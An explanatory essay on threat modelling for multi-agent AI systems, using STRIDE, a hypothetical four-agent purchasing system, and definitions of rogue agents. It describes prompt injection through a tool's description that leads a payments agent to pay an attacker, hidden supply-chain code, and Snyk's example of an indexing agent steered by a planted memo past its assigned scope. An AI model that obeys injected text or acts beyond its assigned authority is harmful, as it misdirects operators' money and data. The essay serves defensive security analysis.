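# Threat modelling for multi-agent AI systems: rogue agents, insider actions and supply-chain insertion

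## Threat models, STRIDE and systems of AI agents

Threat modelling is the practice of working out how attackers, mistakes or accidents could make a system do harm, and deciding what to do about it, preferably while the design can still change. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a short statement by fifteen practitioners, describes it as analysing representations of a system, such as diagrams, to look for security and privacy problems. The result is a threat model, which is a structured account of what the system is, what could go wrong, what its makers do about that, and whether it was enough.

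Threat modelling was developed for ordinary software but now has to cover multi-agent systems, in which several AI programs pass each other messages, tasks or shared data. Some harms in these systems are hard to fit into the usual threat categories. A rogue agent is an AI program inside the system that acts outside its assigned purpose or authority, whatever the cause. An insider action is harm done by a person or program using access that the operator legitimately gave. Supply-chain insertion is the placing of a harmful component in something that the operator obtains from others and trusts.

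### The four questions

Much modern threat modelling follows four questions: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether it did a good job. In *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (2024), Adam Shostack, a consultant who earlier ran the threat-modelling process at Microsoft, explains the wording of these questions, which took shape between 2006 and 2014.

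To answer the first question, a team needs a simple picture of the system and a limit on the scope of the work. Shostack prefers "working on" to "building" because a team that asks what it is building tends to reopen the whole product, including finished parts that are hard to change. He words the second question loosely so that people who don't know security terms can answer it. For the third, a team may reduce a risk, remove it, accept it or transfer it to someone else. Sometimes the right answer is to drop a feature. For example, a company that collects pictures of identity documents at sign-up and never looks at them again takes on a burden with no benefit.

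The fourth question, "Did we do a good job?", began as a mechanical check that the team had a diagram and had found and recorded threats. It widened to cover whether the work was effective and worthwhile. The Threat Modeling Manifesto replaces "good" with "good enough". Shostack grants that this helps beginners, but he thinks it draws attention away from the long term because "good enough" is hard to define.

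### Data-flow diagrams and trust boundaries

Teams often answer the first question with a data-flow diagram, which shows where information is stored and where it moves. Shostack (2008), in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, lists four kinds of element. An external entity is anything outside the designers' control, such as a customer or another company's website. A process is running code. A data store holds data at rest, in a file or a database, and a data flow carries information between the other elements.

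Threat modellers also draw trust boundaries, lines that mark where a system should check data or requests before relying on them. Shostack draws one wherever the two sides have different privileges. In *Threat Modeling*, a Microsoft article from November 2006, Hernan, Lambert and colleagues call boundaries perhaps the most subjective part of the drawing, because trust depends on the purpose, as when people trust a dentist with their teeth but not with their car.

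Their worked example is a server that collects accounting files from a sales force and produces weekly reports. In the first diagram, data goes into a database and nobody reads it. The customer had not mentioned readers, but readers can leak or misuse data, so the second diagram includes them. It also reduces everything on the salespeople's laptops to external entities. An attacker who controls a laptop need not run the company's software or follow its rules, so a model of the server should assume nothing about what happens on the laptops.

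### The six STRIDE categories

For the second question, the best-known aid is STRIDE, an acronym for six categories of threat. Two Microsoft employees, Kohnfelder and Garg (1999), introduced it in *The threats to our products* and recommended it to every product team at the company. Their memo appeared in an internal journal and, according to Shostack + Associates' *20 Years of STRIDE*, was not publicly available for more than a decade.

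Kohnfelder and Garg define a threat as any potential occurrence, "malicious or otherwise", with an undesirable effect on a system's resources. They distinguish it from a vulnerability, the flaw that makes the threat possible, and from an attack, in which a malicious intruder exploits the flaw. Because their definition of a threat doesn't require bad intent, it suits AI programs whose intentions are hard to establish.

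Each STRIDE category covers violations of one property a secure system should have. The examples below follow a chart for developers from *stride chart* (Shostack, 2007). Microsoft had previously asked its teams to brainstorm threats from a diagram, and found that they did much better with some structure.

| Category | Property it violates | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication: the system knows whom it is dealing with | Someone or something passes as another person, program or agent | A site poses as microsoft.com |
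| Tampering | Integrity: data and code change only in proper ways | Someone changes data, code or messages without permission | An intruder alters a program file on disk |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation: nobody can credibly deny an action | Someone denies an action and no evidence settles the matter | A sender denies having sent an email |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality: only the intended people see data | Data reaches someone with no right to it | A customer list appears on a website |
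| Denial of service | Availability: the system works when people need it | Someone blocks or degrades the service | An attacker crashes a website |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation: users do only what they have permission to do | Someone gains abilities without permission | An ordinary user becomes an administrator |

The university textbook chapter *Microsoft Threat Modeling and Threat Modeling Methodology* (2025) separates repudiation from the other five STRIDE categories because the culprit is arranging to be able to deny something rather than attacking the system. The chapter also acknowledges that a threat can belong to several categories, and that none of the six covers bodily injury, such as harm from a misconfigured medical device.

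### Which categories apply to which element

Checking every arrow and box against all six categories would waste effort, so Microsoft matched each type of diagram element with the categories that apply to it. The table below comes from Hernan and colleagues, except for the entry for logs, which comes from Shostack's 2008 paper.

| Element | Spoofing | Tampering | Repudiation | Information disclosure | Denial of service | Elevation of privilege |
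|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External entity | X | | X | | | |
| Process | X | X | X | X | X | X |
| Data store | | X | Logs only | X | X | |
| Data flow | | X | | X | X | |

An outsider can alter, read or block a message in transit. Designers cannot secure an external entity, but they can ask whether it is who it claims to be and whether it could later deny what it did. Logs get an extra entry because a culprit can delete them to remove the evidence.

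Still, the table is based on experience rather than derived from first principles. Shostack traces the method to an unpublished analysis of known software flaws by Shawn Hernan and Michael Howard, and says it suits the kinds of problem for which Microsoft issues updates. Other organisations might extend or replace it. *Final Architecture Specification of security, privacy, and incentive mechanisms* (Kuntze, Repp and colleagues, 2009) changed the table for a European project that distributed content through boxes in people's homes. It added spoofing to data flows, because a process needed different protection depending on what it communicated with, and moved repudiation from entities and processes to the flows.

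A more serious limit, which Hernan and colleagues admit, is that they cannot show that parts which individually resist spoofing will still resist it once joined into a system. In their experience, threats frequently appear only when systems are joined, because joining them breaks assumptions on which each was built. Widening the diagram helps, but Shostack warns that the larger the view, the smaller the share of findings the analysis team can act on. Systems of AI agents are built by joining separate parts, so their modellers have less room to avoid this trade-off.

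### Agents, tools and the links between them

An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. A tool is a function that the agent can call, such as a database search or a payment interface. In a multi-agent system, an orchestrator divides a task and assigns the parts to other agents. Shared memory is a store that several agents read from and write to, so one agent can continue another's work.

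Prompt injection is text placed in an agent's input that the agent wrongly follows as an instruction. It is possible because a language model receives instructions and data as the same kind of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. A sentence in an invoice can therefore act as a command. On a data-flow diagram, agents and tools are processes and shared memory is a data store. The diagram needs more careful reading than usual because any text flowing into an agent may also carry instructions.

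Two protocols commonly connect the parts. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) links AI applications to tools and outside data. The AI company Anthropic introduced it in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol from Google that the Linux Foundation took on, links agents to one another (Linux Foundation, 2025). An agent uses a tool through MCP and delegates work to another agent through A2A (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*).

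Both protocols leave security questions for a threat modeller to settle. The Model Context Protocol specification (2025) warns that calling a tool amounts to running arbitrary code, and that an application should distrust a tool's description unless it comes from a trusted server. Under A2A, an agent publishes a card stating who it is, what it can do and how to reach it. Ghumare explains that the delegating agent sees this card and the progress of the task, but not the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan.

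### A purchasing system

A hypothetical company pays its suppliers using four agents. The intake agent reads invoices and mail. The records agent keeps suppliers' bank details in a register that no other agent may change. The payments agent holds the credentials for the company's bank account and pays into whichever supplier account the records agent gives it. The orchestrator assigns tasks to the other three, following settings and approvals from the finance staff.

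The payments agent calls a tax tool to work out the tax on each invoice. One of the company's developers took this tool from a public registry, to which anyone may contribute. The tool runs on the company's own server, and the payments agent reaches it through MCP. The agents delegate work to each other through A2A, share a memory for notes on open jobs, and record what they do in an action log.

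Five trust boundaries divide the system:

- The outer boundary separates it from suppliers, finance staff, the bank and the public registry.
- The intake boundary surrounds the intake agent, which spends its time reading text from strangers, so the other agents should check what it passes on.
- The records boundary encloses the records agent and the supplier register.
- The payments boundary encloses the payments agent, the only one able to move money.
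- The tool boundary encloses the tax tool, because a stranger wrote the code even though the company runs it.

The orchestrator, the shared memory and the action log are inside the outer boundary but outside the other four. The table below lists the data flows, with each request and its reply in one row.

| | Between | What travels | Boundaries it crosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suppliers and intake agent | Invoices and mail | Outer, intake |
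| 2 | Intake agent and orchestrator | Supplier, amount, due date and account number from each invoice | Intake |
| 3 | Finance staff and orchestrator | Settings and approvals | Outer |
| 4 | Orchestrator and records agent | Requests to look up or change bank details | Records |
| 5 | Records agent and supplier register | Bank details | None |
| 6 | Orchestrator and payments agent | Payment tasks | Payments |
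| 7 | Records agent and payments agent | Bank details for invoices due | Records, payments |
| 8 | Payments agent and tax tool | Invoice amount and country; tax due | Payments, tool |
| 9 | Payments agent and bank | Payment orders | Payments, outer |
| 10 | Public registry and tax tool | The tool's code, description and updates | Outer, tool |
| 11 | All four agents and shared memory | Notes on open jobs | Intake, records, payments |
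| 12 | All four agents and action log | A record of each action | Intake, records, payments |

With five processes (the agents and the tax tool), three data stores, four external entities and these twelve flows, the diagram has 24 elements, near the low end of the 10 to 150 that Shostack reports for a typical diagram at Microsoft. Applying the element table gives 84 checks: 30 for the processes, 8 for the external entities, 10 for the data stores (including repudiation for the log) and 36 for the flows. Some checks deserve less time than others. Flow 5 crosses no boundary, so Hernan and colleagues would give it a lower priority, but they would not skip it as a strict theorist might, since designers misplace boundaries and machines move.

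One of the 84 checks is for information disclosure on flow 7. Suppose that the records agent and the payments agent run on separate machines, and that in the first version of the system bank details travel between them unencrypted. Anyone able to listen on that network can read the account numbers of every supplier due for payment. The eavesdropper does not impersonate anyone, alter anything or gain new rights in the system, and the payments still go out on time. The threat therefore belongs to one category, information disclosure, and affects one element, the flow. Kohnfelder and Garg similarly distinguish an intruder who gets at information directly from one who first has to pose as a legitimate user. The company encrypts the connection, then inspects a sample of the traffic to confirm that the account numbers can no longer be read.

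Other cases are harder to place in a table whose rows are elements and whose columns are kinds of damage. The payments agent might start sending money where nobody told it to. A finance clerk might use her own login to approve a false invoice, or the tax tool's developer might have hidden extra code in it. STRIDE has names for the resulting damage, but "rogue agent", "insider" and "planted component" describe who acted or how something got in. Kohnfelder and Garg put the rogue administrator, and the abuse of trust by software from a trusted source, in a separate list after their six categories.

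## Why insiders and supply-chain insertion fit no single STRIDE category

The argument against giving insider actions or supply-chain insertion a single place in STRIDE has three premises:

1. STRIDE sorts threats by the security property that each one violates.
2. "Insider" names an actor's relation to the system, and "supply-chain insertion" names the route and the time by which something harmful got in.
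3. An insider can violate any of the six properties, and so can an inserted component.

If all three hold, neither "insider" nor "supply-chain insertion" fits a single STRIDE category, though a particular act may still be easy to classify. A finance clerk who passes a supplier's prices to a competitor commits information disclosure. Another clerk with the same access could stop every payment, which is denial of service. A modeller who knows only that the culprit is an insider therefore cannot tell which category applies.

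Spoofing and elevation of privilege each violate a property, but attackers mostly use them as steps towards further damage. In the 2007 Microsoft blog post *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE*, the engineer Larry Osterman notes that a successful elevation of privilege can lead to tampering, and he admits "a ton of overlap" between the categories. Shostack (2014), in *Threat Trees*, handles this overlap by limiting his trees of possible attacks to first-order threats, since someone with full control of a machine can alter almost any file on it. STRIDE therefore classifies each step of an attack by the property it violates, so an attack with several steps may fall into several categories.

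The second premise depends on what "insider" and "insertion" mean. The clerk is an insider whatever she did with her access, and hidden code in the tax tool is an insertion whatever it does once it runs, whether it came in at installation or in a later update.

### The six categories in the purchasing system

The third premise is an empirical claim about what such actors and components could do, so the table applies it to the purchasing system, one STRIDE category at a time.

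| Category | An employee using legitimate access | Hidden code in the tax tool |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | An administrator uses the records agent's key to send bank details in its name | The code finds an access token on the server and poses as the payments agent |
| Tampering | A clerk has the orchestrator replace a supplier's account number with her own | The code edits invoice files on the server |
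| Repudiation | A clerk approves a false invoice, then claims that the orchestrator acted without her | The code contacts outside machines and its developer denies it |
| Information disclosure | A clerk passes a supplier's prices to a competitor | The code sends invoice amounts to its developer |
| Denial of service | A clerk sets the payment limit to zero, so no money goes out | The tool stops answering on the day most invoices fall due |
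| Elevation of privilege | A clerk who may edit settings raises her own approval limit | The tool's description carries a prompt injection that makes the payments agent pay an account of the developer's choosing |

Five of the employee's entries need only a clerk's login. Spoofing is more likely to come from an administrator who manages the agents' keys. The tax tool has a repudiation entry because, unlike the four agents in the data-flow table, it does not write to the action log.

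Some entries for the hidden code assume that it can reach other files on its server. Good isolation would prevent this, but designers do not always provide it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, examined agent programs that people install on their own computers. Every part of these programs runs with the full privileges of the user who started the program, so no internal barrier would contain a fault in one part.

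The table shows what is possible, but not how often it happens. The argument doesn't need all twelve entries, because two different categories in a column are enough to show that the label fits no single STRIDE category. A reader who doubts the spoofing entries can therefore still accept the conclusion.

The simplest insider case is hard to place in any STRIDE category. Suppose the clerk approves a false invoice under her own name, within her limit, and never denies it. The system authenticated her correctly, she had permission to approve invoices, and the log records her approval. The company has lost money, but protection from financial loss is not one of STRIDE's six properties. A modeller can classify the approval as tampering by treating it as a false entry in the payment data. That stretches the category, because the usual controls against tampering, such as file permissions and digital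 signatures, would not have stopped her.

### Two studies that adapted STRIDE

*LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) reviews 198 works on attacks against systems built on large language models and defences for them. It then applies STRIDE to four designs: developing a new chatbot model, a chatbot on a user's own device, a cloud application, and an agent that assists users. It assigns 23 of the 40 risks in its tables to more than one STRIDE category.

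The cloud application and the agent each have an "Insider" row, which covers someone at the cloud provider or the company who changes configuration files or the model, or reads sensitive information. Both rows have the letters for tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. Supply-chain risks vary more. The risk of an attacker impersonating a software vendor has four letters, while the risk of a compromised component stealing a user's conversations has only the one for information disclosure. Together, the supply-chain rows use every letter except the one for repudiation.

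The study therefore supports well the claim that neither insiders nor supply-chain insertion fits a single STRIDE category. It only partly supports the stronger claim that an insider can violate all six properties, because the insider rows have only three letters. The letters also reflect one team's judgement. The layout of the tables is more informative than the letters. Moia and colleagues put insiders and supply chains in a separate column for attack strategies, alongside nine others such as stolen credentials and malware. They needed the column because the letters do not record how an attacker got into a position to do harm.

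The tables also number some of the risks according to a list of the ten leading risks for language-model applications from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit organisation. The two insider rows have no number. This is not unusual, because Moia and colleagues add a number only where one is available, and 18 of the 40 risks have none, including server spoofing and reverse engineering. OWASP's list has an entry for supply chains but none for insiders. An insider's corruption of training data does have OWASP's number for poisoning, but it appears in a row named after the damage, "Data Manipulation", rather than the person.

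Zhang and colleagues modified STRIDE to find flaws in the source code of OpenClaw, an agent program that can run commands, edit files and send messages on its user's computer. They drew a data-flow diagram and asked three questions at each trust boundary: what data an attacker could control, what privileged operation followed, and which part of the code stood between them. From the answers, they derived five categories based on four of STRIDE's six.

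They left out denial of service because it usually shows up as exhausted resources while a program runs, which nobody can see by reading the code. They left out repudiation because they considered log integrity separate from the weaknesses they were looking for. They split tampering into two categories, one for untrusted text that enters the prompt the program builds for its model and one for untrusted data that steers a tool or a command. Different parts of the code handle these, and an auditor who wrote a detection rule for one would miss the other.

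These choices are sensible for reading source code, and they show how much a good set of categories depends on its use. Zhang and colleagues had to make exceptions to their own exclusions. They kept published flaws labelled as resource exhaustion when the fix showed a problem visible in the code, such as a missing size limit, and placed each under the nearest trust boundary.

They claim that their categories are mutually exclusive, but only for detection rules. An analyst goes through the five boundaries in a fixed order and stops at the first one where a check is missing. When untrusted text ends up in a log, for example, the flaw counts as a communication problem because the repair belongs where the program writes the log. This procedure gives each rule a single category, but a threat can still span several. A harmful add-on from a marketplace could exploit a careless loader, weak isolation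 or a missing check at installation, and those fall into three of the five categories.

Detection improved with rules grouped into the narrower categories. On 217 published flaws that the team had set aside, adding these rules raised the share detected from 21.7% to 66.8% with one code-analysis tool and from 13.8% to 75.1% with another. A flaw counted as detected if the tool raised an alarm anywhere in a file that the repair had changed. Of 50 alarms the team checked on the current version of OpenClaw, only six were real. The team did not compare its categories with another set, so the improvement may come more from the individual rules than from how they were grouped. No such rule would catch the finance clerk, because the code checks whether a caller may perform an action, and she is allowed to.

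### What a good taxonomy requires

Complaints about overlap assume some standard that a classification ought to meet. John Howard (1997) gave one in his doctoral thesis, *An Analysis of Security Incidents on the Internet*, which classified more than 4,000 incidents. He wanted categories to be:

- mutually exclusive, so that an item in one category is in no other
- exhaustive, so that every item has a category
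- unambiguous, so that the criteria are clear
- repeatable, so that different people classify an item alike
- accepted, so that others are willing to use them
- useful, so that they give insight into the field.

Ulf Lindqvist and Erland Jonsson (1997) set similar standards in *How to Systematically Classify Computer Security Intrusions*, based on experiments in which students attacked a university computer system. They asked for exclusive and exhaustive categories with clear criteria, and added that the terms should follow established usage and that people without security expertise should be able to understand the scheme. Lindqvist also co-wrote *LLM in the Middle*, whose STRIDE tables do not meet his earlier standard of exclusivity. This is consistent with his earlier work because the tables use STRIDE to describe risks and are not presented as a taxonomy.

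STRIDE does poorly on the first two standards. Its categories overlap, and some harms, such as bodily injury, fall outside all six. Repeatability is also doubtful. Zhang and colleagues match spoofing with failures to check who is calling and what that caller may do, and they give privilege escalation as an example. Most readers of STRIDE would look for it under elevation of privilege, which Zhang and colleagues match with missing isolation.

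In *A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies* (1996), Matt Bishop and David Bailey explained why careful analysts can disagree in this way. They tried to place known flaws in earlier classifications, and the same flaw fell into different classes depending on the level of abstraction and the point of view. One flaw was in a program that reported who was using a machine but did not check the length of the requests it received. An analyst looking at the program would call this a failure to validate input, while one looking at the operating system would say the machine ran an attacker's data as instructions.

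A harmful tool description in the purchasing system has the same ambiguity. Nothing is wrong on the connection between the tax tool and the payments agent, because the description arrives exactly as its author wrote it. Inside the agent, an outside developer's text has changed the instructions the agent follows, which looks like tampering. At the level of the whole company, that developer can now move the company's money, which is elevation of privilege. Two modellers could give different answers and both be right about the level they had in mind.

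Better definitions might make STRIDE more repeatable, for instance by fixing the level at which a team classifies threats. They would not make insiders or supply-chain insertion fit a single category, because the six categories are kinds of damage, while "insider" describes a person and "supply-chain insertion" describes a route.

### Objections

Not every insider action is elevation of privilege. Microsoft defines elevation of privilege as gaining privileges that one would not normally have, and the clerk gained none by approving a false invoice, even if her permission covered only genuine ones. Moia and colleagues seem to read the category the same way, since their insider rows describe people who already have privileged access and omit the E for elevation of privilege.

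The reply does point to a real ambiguity, since "permission" can mean what the software allows or what the employer has agreed to. Under the second meaning, the clerk did act without permission, but so did the clerk who leaked prices and the one who stopped the payments. Elevation of privilege then covers nearly every deliberate harm, which makes it of little use in choosing a defence. Insiders do sometimes elevate their privileges, as when the clerk raises her own limit, and the category fits those cases.

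Supply-chain insertion can look like tampering because the system now contains harmful code. That description is right when a criminal breaks into the registry and alters the tax tool. A digital signature, which lets a recipient check who issued a file and whether it has changed since, may reveal the alteration. But if the tool's own developer writes the harmful code, signs it and publishes it, nobody has altered the tool, the signature is valid, and the company installs it with full permission. The hidden code might later tamper with invoices or only copy them.

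If any improper change to the company's system counted as tampering, the category would cover every unwelcome component, whatever it did. That definition would also lead the company to check signatures, which cannot reveal a dishonest author.

A more practical reply is that overlap does not matter because STRIDE exists to help people find threats. Shostack, its best-known teacher, takes this view. O'Reilly's *STRIDE*, a chapter from his 2014 book on threat modelling, describes using STRIDE as "more like an elicitation technique", a way to draw out ideas from people who already understand the categories. His 2008 paper similarly calls the element-by-element version a "threat enumeration technique". On this view, as long as a team notices the dishonest clerk, it hardly matters whether it does so under tampering or repudiation.

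This is right as a defence of STRIDE for finding threats, but teams also use the categories after they have found them. Microsoft says that each category has its own set of possible remedies, so a team that has classified a threat should know how to deal with it. A companion post from Microsoft, *Threat Modeling Again, What does STRIDE have to do with threat modeling?*, recalls that early teams went through a diagram part by part, asking what the spoofing or tampering threat to each part was, and did not yet group threats by category. Once a team groups threats this way, overlap between the categories starts to cause problems.

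One problem with placing a risk in several STRIDE categories is that totals become hard to interpret. If a manager tallied Moia and colleagues' 40 risks by category, the total would be 97, and it could later fall just because someone assigned fewer categories to each risk.

Dividing ownership by STRIDE category causes a more serious problem. If the purchasing company gives spoofing to the team that manages logins, tampering to the database team and information disclosure to the privacy officer, responsibility for the clerk's possible misdeeds is split among them. No one is responsible for requiring a second person to approve changes to bank details, or for asking how much access a clerk needs. With the tax tool, no one is responsible for deciding whether to trust its developer. A team can avoid this by naming one owner for each threat, but it can't use the STRIDE category to choose that owner.

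Adding categories for insiders and the supply chain to STRIDE would create overlaps, because STRIDE sorts threats by what an attacker does, not by who the attacker is or how the threat enters the system. A clerk who leaks prices would belong under both "insider" and "information disclosure". The two new categories would also overlap with each other, since a developer at the company might knowingly install a harmful tool.

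Adding a category makes more sense when the missing item is a kind of damage. A company that runs medical devices might well add bodily safety, but a team should first check whether an existing category already covers the damage. For example, the US standards institute NIST treats misuse of a model as a separate kind of attack goal, whereas Moia and colleagues put it under integrity. Facts about people and routes are better kept in a separate list, like Kohnfelder and Garg's, which includes a rogue administrator.

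### Describing a threat by actor, access, route and property

That separate list can become part of every entry in a threat model. The modeller describes each threat in four parts:

- The actor is the person, organisation or agent whose act causes the harm, along with its relation to the system's operator.
- The access is what the actor could already do before the harmful act.
- The route is the way the harm reached its target, including when it entered.
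- The property is what the harm violates, in STRIDE's terms.

The idea has precedents in attack taxonomies. Howard described an attack as a chain of attackers, tools, access, results and objectives, and Lindqvist and Jonsson classified an intrusion's technique separately from its result. In the purchasing system, the four parts are as follows.

| Threat | Actor | Access | Route | Property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
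| A clerk sells a supplier's prices | Employee | Sees invoices awaiting approval | Copies them during ordinary work | Confidentiality |
| A clerk redirects a supplier's payments | Employee | May request changes to bank details | False request through the orchestrator | Integrity |
| The tax tool sends invoice amounts to its developer | Outside developer | None at first; the tool later receives invoice amounts | Public registry, at installation | Confidentiality |
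| A criminal replaces the tax tool with a version that stops working | Outsider | Stolen registry account | Public registry, in an update | Integrity, then availability |

"Insider" describes the first two columns after the threat's name, and "supply-chain insertion" describes the route, so both can apply to the same threat. The table also separates cases that STRIDE groups together. The clerk's sale of prices and the tool's leak are both information disclosure. Encrypting the connections would prevent neither, because the clerk and the tool both receive the data legitimately. The company could stop the tool from contacting outside machines, but for the clerk it would have to limit what she sees or watch for unusual copying.

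Recording who has access also helps in judging how likely a threat is. Moia and colleagues scored their risks with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a standard method for rating the severity of software flaws. They found that insider threats get the same score whether a company runs a model on its own machines or on a cloud provider's. In the cloud, the provider's staff may have access as well as the company's, so there are more potential culprits, and a record of who has access would show this.

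The four parts take longer to fill in than a single letter, and the actor may remain unknown for months after an incident. Access and route can also be hard to tell apart. A stolen password, for example, is both the thief's access and the way the thief got in. A team has to settle such cases in advance if it wants different people to give the same answers, and no study has yet measured how often they would. When an attack has several steps, the team also needs to say which property each step violates, as in the last row of the table.

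### CAPEC, ATT&CK and STPA-Sec

Teams that do not want to devise their own descriptions can use existing schemes that already separate some of these parts. The Common Attack Pattern Enumeration and Classification (CAPEC), a catalogue from the US non-profit MITRE, arranges the same attacks in more than one view. One view groups them by domain, such as software, hardware, social engineering or the supply chain, and another by mechanism, such as injecting unexpected items or subverting access control. The pattern "Manipulation During Distribution" appears under the supply chain in the domain view and under the manipulation of system resources in the mechanism view. Neither view has a group for insiders, so a team would still have to record the actor separately.

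ATT&CK, also from MITRE, describes techniques attackers have used in real intrusions and groups them by purpose. It places supply-chain compromise under initial access, the stage at which an attacker gets into a system, and places actions such as collecting data or disrupting a service under later stages. This closely matches the second premise of the argument, because insertion gets an attacker into a system but does not determine what damage follows.

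Insiders are harder to fit into ATT&CK because they start with access. A clerk with a valid login doesn't need to break in, so her attack starts at a later stage. ATT&CK does cover the use of valid accounts, and because a technique can serve more than one purpose, it lists this one under several, including initial access and privilege escalation.

STPA-Sec, the security version of system-theoretic process analysis, begins instead with the outcomes the operator most wants to avoid. Sahay, Sepulveda Estay and colleagues (2022), in *A Comparative Risk Analysis on CyberShip System with STPA-Sec, STRIDE and CORAS*, applied it to a model of a ship. They listed unacceptable losses, such as harm to the crew or damage to the ship, then hazards that could lead to them, such as uncontrolled manoeuvring. Next they looked for unsafe control actions, which are commands that create a hazard in particular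 circumstances.

One such command starts the pump that fills or empties the ship's ballast tanks. The engine controller may send it after receiving wrong figures from the bridge. The ship can then become unbalanced even though every part works as designed. Sahay and colleagues consider the method's ability to find dangers in the interactions between sound components a main advantage. Hernan and colleagues acknowledged that their element-by-element method could not rule out such dangers.

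In STPA-Sec, a control action can be unsafe in four ways. For the payments agent's command to pay a supplier, these would be:

- The agent pays when it should not, for example on a false invoice.
- It fails to pay an invoice that is due.
- It pays too early, before the goods arrive, or too late.
- It goes on too long or stops too soon, for example by repeating a monthly payment after a contract has ended.

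The first of these covers a dishonest clerk, a harmful tax tool and a payments agent that has gone wrong by itself. The modeller can therefore require a check before any payment leaves, such as matching the invoice to a recorded delivery, without deciding what kind of attacker to expect. This suits systems of AI agents, where the cause of a bad action may be hard to establish.

STPA-Sec's findings depend on the losses that people list at the start, so it would help less with the clerk who sells prices if the team had thought only about payments. STRIDE's six categories can remind the team to consider confidentiality too, and Sahay and colleagues suggest feeding the threats that STRIDE finds into STPA-Sec. In the last stage of STPA-Sec, the team looks for the causes of each unsafe action and so has to ask again about people and routes. A second approver would help against the clerk's false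 invoice, but if hidden code in the tax tool caused the payment, the company also has to remove the tool.

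## What counts as a rogue agent

"Rogue agent" has no settled definition. Some definitions are based on cause, such as an attacker taking over the agent, its maker building it to do harm, or the agent pursuing a goal that nobody intended. Others are based on status, such as being unregistered or unapproved. Under a behavioural definition, an agent inside the system is rogue if it acts outside its assigned purpose or authority, regardless of cause or status.

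These approaches give different answers even in simple cases. Suppose the payments agent in the purchasing system sends money to an account that nobody asked it to pay. The agent is not rogue by status, because the company approved it. Nobody can say whether it is rogue by cause until an investigation ends. It is rogue by behaviour from that payment on.

If a clerk connects her own agent to the finance inbox without telling anyone, and it sorts her mail as she asked, the agent is rogue by status. Whether it is also rogue by behaviour depends on whether the company lets staff hand such work to software, because the agent has only the authority that the clerk could pass on.

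An agent's status is easy to check if the company keeps a register of its agents, and an unregistered agent is a good reason to investigate. OWASP's Agentic AI Threats and Mitigations taxonomy describes an attacker who exploits weak access controls to create a "shadow agent" with legitimate credentials. A register might expose that agent but would not reveal that an approved agent had gone wrong.

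The cause of an agent's behaviour matters more once a company has to repair something. In a 2024 series on rogue AI, the security company Trend Micro distinguished malicious rogues, which someone designs to attack, from accidental ones and from "subverted" ones, which an attacker turns rogue through poisoned training data or prompt injection. But if a company used these categories to define a rogue agent, it would have to diagnose the cause before it could say whether it had one.

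The behavioural definition avoids the wait, but it works only if somebody has written down what the agent is for. *Rogue agents*, a lesson from the security vendor Snyk, proposes doing this in the agent's manifest, a machine-readable file that usually lists its identity, tools and capabilities. The manifest would also state which inputs the agent should use and what it should produce, and the surrounding software would block anything else. Snyk concedes that most teams have never written such a specification for any system. For the payments agent, one sentence would help a lot: it pays approved invoices into the accounts that the records agent supplies.

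### OWASP's wording

OWASP includes rogue agents in two lists, with different wording. One is a taxonomy of 17 threats, whose entry for rogue agents covers "malicious or compromised AI agents" that work outside normal monitoring and take unauthorised actions or leak data. A separate entry, for misaligned and deceptive behaviours, covers agents that develop harmful strategies without an attacker's involvement. The taxonomy is inconsistent about this, because its longer description of the second entry includes attackers who use prompt injection.

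The other list is a top ten, in which rogue agents come last, as ASI10. The announcement, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), associated the entry with "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action", which is closer to the taxonomy's entry for misaligned agents than to its entry for rogue ones. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a slide presentation, used two other wordings. Its summary of the release candidate describes "compromised or malicious" agents that deviate from their intended goals, while a later slide describes an agent that becomes "misaligned or compromised". Read literally, the first wording leaves out an agent that goes wrong without an attacker, and the second leaves out an agent that was harmful from the start.

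According to *OWASP ASI10*, a glossary entry by the vendor PointGuard AI, ASI10 in the top ten covers the loss of "behavioral integrity" once an agent begins to diverge, not the intrusion that set it off. Prompt injection, goal hijacking and supply-chain tampering can all start the divergence, and each has its own entry. Snyk teaches the same distinction.

The rule separates the actor from the route, as the four-part description of a threat does. If the tax tool's description contains a prompt injection, the description is the route for the harm. Once the payments agent pays the tool's developer, that agent is also rogue. The company has to deal with both the tool and the agent, because removing the tool does not recover the money or clear any instructions the agent has stored.

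Snyk illustrates the later stage with a fictional agent called Indexer, which reads documents from approved repositories and updates a company's search index. One document, written like an ordinary memo, recommends broader coverage and treats reader engagement as the best sign of value. Indexer's model takes this as guidance about its own task and keeps applying it. It starts following links to files outside the approved repositories, which its permissions allow. Other agents begin to rely on the larger index. Security advisories, which few people open, drop out of the search results, and a compliance review misses a known flaw.

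Investigators find no forbidden action in the logs. Snyk attributes this to access controls, which check whether an agent may do something, not whether the action still serves the agent's purpose. But under the behavioural definition, Indexer counts as rogue early on, when it first reads from a repository that nobody assigned to it.

The start of divergence is harder to identify when an agent obeys an injected instruction once and then returns to normal. The payments agent might read a hidden command, make one false payment and handle the next hundred invoices correctly. It was rogue during that payment because it acted outside its purpose. It may still be rogue, depending on what remains in its memory, so the company should check its memory before letting it continue.

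### Five cases and how to tell them apart

A strange payment could have at least five explanations, each with its own evidence and remedy.

| Case | Evidence that would identify it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| An agent taken over by injected text | The instruction is in a message, document or memory that the agent read, and the conduct stops without it | Remove the text from every store and check the agents that received its output |
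| An agent built to be harmful | Harmful instructions or code in the agent itself, and the conduct returns in a fresh copy with clean inputs | Remove the agent for good and trace its supplier |
| An agent pursuing an unintended goal | No planted text or code, and its departures consistently serve some target | Change the target, add limits and test again |
| A faulty agent | A bug, wrong setting or false output explains the conduct, which serves no consistent end | Repair the fault and reverse its effects |
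| An outside program posing as an agent | The message came from an unknown machine or key, and the real agent has no record of sending it | Block the impostor and repair the identity check |

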